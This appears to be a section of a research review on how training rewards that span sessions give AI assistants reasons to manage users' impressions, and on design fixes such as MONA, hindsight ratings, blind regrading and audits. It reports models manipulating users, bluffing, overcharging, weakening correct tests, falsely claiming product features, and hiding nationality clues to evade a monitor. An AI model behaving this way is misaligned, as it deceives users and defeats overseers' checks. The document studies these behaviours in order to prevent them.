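An expert can cheat in three ways. It can use the cheap treatment on a large problem (under-treatment), use the expensive one on a small problem (over-treatment), or give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one (overcharging).

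Each market ran for 16 rounds. In half of the markets, experts kept the same labels, so customers could recognize those who had treated them before. In the other half, the labels changed every round. Reputation was private, since customers couldn't see what happened to other customers. Economic theory predicts that keeping the same labels wouldn't change how selfish experts behave over a known number of rounds, for the same reason that an ordinary monopolist gives in to every rival when everyone knows it is ordinary.

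Erlei and Meub also varied the objective in the experts' prompts. The table gives the regression estimates, in percentage points, of how recognizable experts differed from anonymous ones in markets with no rules against cheating. The figures cover the experts' intended decisions for all customers, including those who went elsewhere:

| Objective in the expert's prompt | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Overcharging |
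|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.7 | No estimate | −2.1 |
| Maximize its own payoff | No clear effect | No estimate | −1.8 |
| Fairness between expert and customer | No clear effect | +21.6 | No clear effect |
| Maximize the total payoff | −7.4 | +11.3 | −11.7 |

Customers find out about under-treatment because their problem remains. After over-treatment, the problem is gone, and they can't tell that a cheaper treatment would have worked. An expert that wants to look good therefore has a reason to avoid under-treatment but not over-treatment. This fits the results for the total-payoff objective but doesn't establish that reputation caused them in this way. Erlei and Meub attribute the high rate of over-treatment by fairness-minded experts to attempts to equalize payoffs, since the expensive treatment leaves the customer with less.

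The experts' objective affected their plans far more than reputation did. Experts with no stated objective, or with instructions to maximize their own payoff, planned to under-treat nearly every customer with a large problem, whether or not the customer could recognize the expert. Experts told to care about fairness or the total payoff rarely planned to under-treat such customers.

One result from a separate comparison with human markets also conflicts with the table. When customers can recognize experts, the overcharging rate of experts with no stated objective rises from 62% to 100%, whereas in the human experiment it fell from 79% to 62%.

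A record of past conduct creates little incentive to behave well if the evaluator doesn't act on it, and the customers made little use of what they remembered. They entered the market when prices were low and kept returning to experts who had cheated them. When the experts were selfish, the customers in a market earned a total of $55 over 16 rounds if they could recognize the experts and $160 if they couldn't, compared with $102 if they had stayed out. When the experts had no stated objective, recognition raised the customers' earnings from $103 to $184.

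### Prompted strategy and learned behaviour

The models in the Confidence Game and the expert markets received no training reward. Their payoffs were numbers in a prompt, and their choices did not change their weights. Such experiments can reveal run-time strategy, meaning what a model works out and does once it is told that an evaluator's opinion affects its payoff. They cost little to run, so researchers can repeat them across many beliefs and objectives. Researchers can also compare each choice with the best possible one.

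But a model that bluffs when instructed to maximize fees is partly following instructions, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do for an ordinary user who hadn't mentioned fees. The evidence is weaker still because the results are sensitive to wording and each of the two studies tested only one model.

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, training on ratings taught the model to manipulate some users, though nobody had told it to manipulate them or to pursue ratings. These experiments bear more directly on what a company's feedback system might teach an assistant, although the simulated users determine which behaviour is rewarded. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study with real people, which found that RLHF could teach models to convince annotators that wrong answers were right.

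Observing a learned behaviour isn't enough to tell whether it came from a reinforced habit or from reasoning about later reward. Williams and colleagues investigated this by having a trained therapy model write out its reasoning, which it had not done during training. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, often while planning to deceive them for their own benefit, and rarely stated an openly harmful motive. This would fit a habit with a justification added afterwards, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

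The experiments also differ in which of the three conditions for reputation they include:

| Experiment | Carry-over | Credit for later reward through training | Inference about a lasting trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk and political questions | No | No | No |
| Advice on an action | Within one conversation | Within one conversation | No |
| Confidence Game | Between two rounds | None, since nobody trained the model | Yes, honesty and ability |
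| Expert markets | Possible over 16 rounds | None, since nobody trained the model | Possible, but customers relied mainly on price |

No published study appears to have trained a model on reward summed across sessions with an evaluator who remembers the earlier ones. Research on memory across sessions has mostly examined the agent's own notes. For example, *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models with and without memory of earlier sessions. When users had asked an agent to skip confirmation on minor coding chores, it later skipped confirmation and checks on simulated high-stakes tasks. Notes from legitimate repairs to outdated software tests also led agents to weaken correct tests. These agents were applying old permissions too widely, which can happen without any incentive to protect a reputation.

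## Design choices that weaken or remove the incentive

Developers can decide how to reward an assistant that has memory before anyone runs that experiment. The assistant has an incentive to manage impressions across sessions only when both carry-over and credit are present, so removing either one removes the incentive. A third approach keeps both and tries to ensure that only good work makes a good impression.

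### Ending credit at the session boundary

The simplest way to keep rewards in later sessions from reinforcing behavior in earlier ones is to reward each session separately. In the example of the trivial error, training then ignores the user's next rating and discourages the concession.

The rule has to cover the whole training process. A reward model that predicts return visits makes today's score depend on what users are expected to do next week, and A/B tests can also select for return visits. Context swapping can block this kind of selection in simple games, but it failed in the recommendation simulation.

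Krueger and colleagues also point out that removing an incentive is different from prohibiting a behaviour. An assistant with no incentive to change a user's opinions may still change them by accident. The researchers often prefer removing the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences fixed, because good arguments and new evidence should change minds.

The drawback is that training no longer reinforces behavior whose benefits come in a later session. For example, an assistant that spends time documenting its work today gets no credit when the notes save the user an hour next week.

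### MONA

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, tries to recover some of that foresight without using later rewards. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind train each step only on its own reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. If rₜ is the immediate reward and Aₜ is this approval, the two objectives for the action at step t are:

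Ordinary reinforcement learning: maximize E[ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … ]

MONA: maximize rₜ + Aₜ

An agent in ordinary training learns foresight from the rewards it later receives, whatever caused them. MONA relies instead on what the overseer expects to happen, so an action gets extra credit only if the overseer can see why it would help.

Suppose that, in the business-plan example, an overseer scores each first reply only by the quality of the plan it should lead to. Asking about the forecast scores 0.80. Starting to write scores 0.60, and so does agreeing with the forecast first, because it leads to the same plan. Training then favours asking the question and gives agreeing no advantage over simply starting to write. But if the overseer predicts the user's final rating instead, agreeing scores 0.75 and the incentive to flatter returns.

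Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, each designed so that an early action could make a later reward easier to obtain:

| Environment | Intended behaviour | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Write tests for a problem, then code that passes them | Write correct but very simple tests, then poor code that passes | Write more varied tests and better code |
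| Loan applications | Summarize an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide clues to nationality in the summary | Decide without using nationality |
| Camera | Push one box into a hole | Block the camera that ends the game, then push in two boxes | Push in one box |

The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps each. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed the second step's reward back to the first. In the coding environment, ordinary training earned more reward, while MONA did better on high-quality tests not used in training.

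In the loan environment, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The model trained the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, yet it made better decisions than should have been possible without knowing nationality. It described similar finances in a more doubtful tone for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

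*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the released data for a version of the camera game with a neural network. Agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games, while those trained with MONA cheated in none and did the intended task in 99.9%.

None of these environments includes a person whose opinion of the agent it could improve, but they show that ending credit across steps can prevent an agent from using one step to weaken the evaluation of the next. The flattering reports in the payment task also weakened the evaluation of the next step.

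### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on keeping observed outcomes out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by having a frozen copy of the model finish each loan application and using the result as the approval for the summary. The model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though each step was still optimized separately.

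They describe several ways to produce approval. In the most cautious, the overseer asks whether an action would help her finish the task herself. In a less restrictive method, which they expect to be right in many cases, she asks how useful the action seems if the agent carries on. She could also have a prediction market forecast the reward, but traders might notice that a summary reveals nationality, predict a high reward, and never mention the problem. In the least cautious method, she observes the real outcome and calculates the approval from it, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on return visits would probably be close to this last method, because it would credit anything that had brought users back, whether or not anyone understood why.

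Heath replaced perfect approval with two simple learned classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other the chance that it belonged to cheating. The reward was the difference between the two estimates. The best run never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of games. An agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath's runs also had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed.

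MONA can also reduce performance even when approval works well, because an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for present systems because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also mentions the loss of performance and warns that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval.

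An agent may win undeserved approval by persuading the overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control its present reward and approval. For instance, it might describe an ordinary edit as an investment in the project's future. They suggest that the agent could explain each action before the overseer scores it, but acknowledge that these explanations make such persuasion more likely.

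MONA's effect therefore depends on the size of a step. If a whole six-hour coding task counts as one step, MONA does not remove the incentive to write a flattering report at hour two. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A developer can also count real rewards for a fixed number of steps and use approval for everything after that. In the camera game, counting real rewards for more steps made up for inaccurate approval but eventually brought the cheating back.

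### Evaluators who don't know the past

Carry-over disappears if the person or program rating a session has no information about earlier ones. A developer can give an automated grader only the current session, so that the same session gets the same score whatever came before. The session may still reveal some history, for example when a user writes "you were right last time" or the assistant quotes its notes.

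A grader without history also can't detect when an assistant contradicts last week's advice or forgets a promise. The developer could keep a separate list of commitments and have a second program deduct a fixed amount for each broken one, however charming the assistant has been. This still links the sessions, but through a specific fact that someone can check.

The assistant itself can keep its memory. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), a simulation of repeated social encounters, suggests that deleting it would hurt performance. In the harder scenarios, GPT-4o scored 6.9 for reaching its goals with memory of earlier encounters and 5.9 without it, each plus or minus about 0.5.

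Human raters can't forget on request, but a company can assign a different one to each session. How many it needs depends on how long impressions last. In the example of the trivial error, conceding lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 now and raises the user's next rating by 0.3. Suppose the company draws a rater at random from a pool of ten for every session, and γ is 0.9. If the good impression affects only the next session, the expected gain is 0.027, too little to make conceding worthwhile. If it raises all of that rater's later ratings by 0.3, the total expected gain is 0.27, which is enough. The pool would need more than 27 raters to prevent this.

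Rotating raters also loses knowledge. A supervisor who has followed a project for months will notice that an agent has dropped a requirement without saying so, while a new rater may not know the requirement existed. And a company can't rotate its users, so rotation helps only if the reward comes from someone other than the users.

Blind regrading is a compromise in which the user rates the session as usual, and someone who doesn't know the assistant's record later rates the stored transcript. Evaluators in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) similarly rated complete games on five scales without knowing which model had played or how it had been trained. They could also read the players' private beliefs and intentions. The researchers told them not to give a high score just because the good side had won.

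Judges may recognize a model by its style even when its name is hidden. In *PieArena* (2026), language models judged negotiation transcripts without knowing which models had taken part or how they had ranked before. Because judges might still have recognized models from their own family, the researchers removed all same-family scores and ranked the 13 models again. No model moved more than two places.

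Regrading can also measure carry-over. If users rate the same answer 0.8 after a concession and 0.5 after an argument, while blind graders give both 0.65, the difference comes from the users' history with the assistant. But blind graders may not know what the user needed, and flattery in the transcript can still influence them.

### Ratings given after the outcome

The next group of methods lets the evaluator form an opinion but gives her better evidence. In Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before judging the conversation. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and the method has four steps:

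1. The assistant advises a user, who then makes a decision.
2. A separate language model simulates what happens next, such as whether a television has the resolution the user wanted.
3. The evaluator compares two conversations in the light of their outcomes.
4. Training favours the conversation that the evaluator prefers.

In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator predicts the outcome, and the assistant can influence that prediction by sounding optimistic. In RLHS, the simulation doesn't depend on how the assistant described the options, so even if the simulation contains errors, the assistant has no incentive to encourage them.

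Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger Llama model played the user and simulated the outcomes. For each task they collected 11,000 comparisons. The assistant could see the features of three options, while the user had to ask about them. The researchers scored the user's decision as 0 if she chose nothing and −1 if her choice didn't meet her requirement. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid.

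As ordinary training progressed on the shopping task, users' satisfaction rose but the quality of their decisions fell. One model claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The model trained with hindsight told the user that none of the options had it.

The researchers then tested two of the trained models on 200 people in shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

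| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with the two models when the conversation ended, so a release test based on immediate ratings would have missed the difference. The study was simple, however. The researchers gave participants their requirements and used the trained models to generate the assistant's replies in advance. Liang and colleagues say that complex, multi-stage decisions will need more adaptable simulations.

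Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback because it rewards outcomes. They agree that it addresses sycophancy in a single reply, but argue that an agent working over several steps could learn to produce outcomes that merely look good, as the loan model did with its frozen copy. The objection is stronger if the agent can influence the outcome other than by doing the job. A shopping assistant can't change a television's resolution, but a coding agent that writes its own tests can change whether they pass, and a companion chatbot can change how happy its user says she is.

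### Audits and checks on confidence

When an outcome takes months or is expensive to check, a developer can audit a random sample of sessions instead. In an earlier example, bluffing a trusting user earned 0.9 and admitting uncertainty earned 0.7. Suppose audits always detect a bluff and the user never does. Auditing one session in five removes bluffing's 0.2 advantage if the penalty is 1. If the developer audits only one in twenty, the penalty has to be 4, and rare, large penalties make training noisier.

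Audits have to sample work at random. If a supervisor audits only the work that looks suspicious, a flattering report can still reduce the chance of an audit. The developer must also match each audit result to the original reply, which may come from an older version of the model.

Another check compares an agent's stated confidence with its results. A scoring rule is "proper" if an agent gets the highest expected score by reporting its true belief. One such rule is 1 − (c − z)², where c is the stated chance of success and z is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On a hard task from the Confidence Game, with a 0.15 chance of success, an agent that honestly reports 0.15 has an expected score of 0.87, while an agent that claims 0.85 has an expected score of 0.38.

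This may not be enough if the agent also benefits from being given the task. The user in that game delegates only after a confident report, and otherwise never sees a result. If the developer scores only delegated tasks, an honest report on a hard task earns nothing, while a bluff earns 0.38 plus the fee of 0.10. The developer could instead have the agent attempt every task in a sandbox, including those the user doesn't delegate. An honest report then earns 0.87 and a bluff earns 0.48. Arghal and colleagues note that earlier research had found that scoring rules can fail to favor honesty when the forecast affects the decision or the forecaster has a stake in it.

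More capable agents would still need these checks. Arghal and colleagues calculated how much a trusting user loses when every agent is strategic. She loses 562% of what an honest agent could have gained her if none of the agents is capable, and still loses 36% if all of them are.

Companies can also change which user behaviour counts as success. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people delegate, check and intervene when they should, instead of relying on approval alone. A supervisor who lets an agent make routine edits but reviews its payment code would then count as a better result than one who accepts everything.

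How a judge's opinion is converted into a reward also affects the incentive. In Hörner and Onuchic's model of an expert and a quack, rewarding each speaker in proportion to the judge's belief in their expertise encourages the quack to give moderate answers that the judge probably already agrees with. If only the speaker she picks is rewarded, the judge can counteract this through how she chooses between them. Asking raters to choose an answer may therefore create different incentives from asking how much they trust each assistant.

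### Testing for impression management

A direct test would offer a model a higher rating later if it accepts a lower one now. Krueger and colleagues' game against one's past self offers this kind of trade. They made the game extremely simple so that a learner that could detect the incentive would almost certainly act on it. In a complicated environment, a model may fail to pursue an incentive just because the task is too hard.

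The trivial error provides a suitable choice for a language model. Researchers could train four copies of the same model, varying whether reward covers both sessions and whether the same evaluator returns. The second answer would stay the same word for word. With the earlier numbers and γ at 0.9, the average updates to the log-odds of conceding would be:

| | Separate reward for each session | Reward summed over both sessions |
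|---|---|---|
| Same evaluator, who remembers | −0.025 | +0.043 |
| New evaluator, who knows nothing | −0.025 | −0.025 |

Conceding should become more common only in the copy that has both carry-over and credit. If it also becomes more common in another copy, later reward may be affecting that copy's training through the reward model or the choice of which training run to keep. With 200 trials per copy, the difference between rates of 50% and 60% would be about twice its standard error.

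The researchers should repeat the test with a choice that harms the user, such as hiding an error she would never find. A model that admits trivial errors but hides serious ones has learned to manage the user's opinion of it, while one that admits both may have learned to be honest.

A similar test could detect retention-seeking. Suppose a complete answer to the question about the bicycle brake earns 0.8 and the user doesn't come back. A partial answer earns 0.6, but she returns for the rest and rates that session 0.8. If each session is rewarded separately, the complete answer earns more. If rewards are summed across sessions with γ = 0.9, the partial answer earns 1.32 and the complete answer 0.8, even though nobody has added a retention metric. This is because every extra session adds reward when ratings are always positive. Averaging the ratings removes the advantage in this example, since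 the partial answer then earns 0.7.

A test could compare how often models withhold the second half of an answer when trained on separate, summed or averaged ratings. Researchers could also use the method of contrasting beliefs that Højmark and colleagues applied to o3. They would teach one copy of a model that its grader rewards return visits and another copy that its grader rewards finished tasks, then compare how completely each copy answers.

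### The cost of removing later reward

The credit that teaches a model to manage opinions can also teach it patience, follow-through and honest admission of error. The assistant that noticed an error in its previous answer shows the conflict. The table gives the reward for admitting the error minus the reward for saying nothing, with γ at 0.9 where it applies:

| Training design | The user would find the error | She would never find it |
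|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each session | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Reward summed over both sessions | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Summed reward, second session graded without history | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Separate reward, plus approval of 0.2 for an admission | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Separate reward, plus a penalty of 0.5 for hidden errors and audits of 40% of sessions | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Summed reward can encourage honesty in some cases and discourage it in others. Breaking credit or carry-over removes both effects and leaves a small incentive to stay silent. To give the agent an incentive to be honest in both cases, the developer has to reward honesty directly, through an overseer who values admissions or an audit that finds hidden errors. The audit works only if it can find errors that the user can't.

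Removing an agent's stake in later trust can also make bluffing worse, as it does for agents with fragile reputations in the Confidence Game.

Developers can remove part of the conflict by rewarding later results but not later opinions. In the payment task, training could reward the agent's work based on whether refunds still function a month later, but not on how warmly the supervisor rates its next project. The agent could then learn to test thoroughly and document its work without being rewarded for her goodwill. Separating results from opinions is hardest when the user's feelings are part of the result, as in emotional support, or when nobody checks the answer, as with the symptom the assistant told the user not to worry about.
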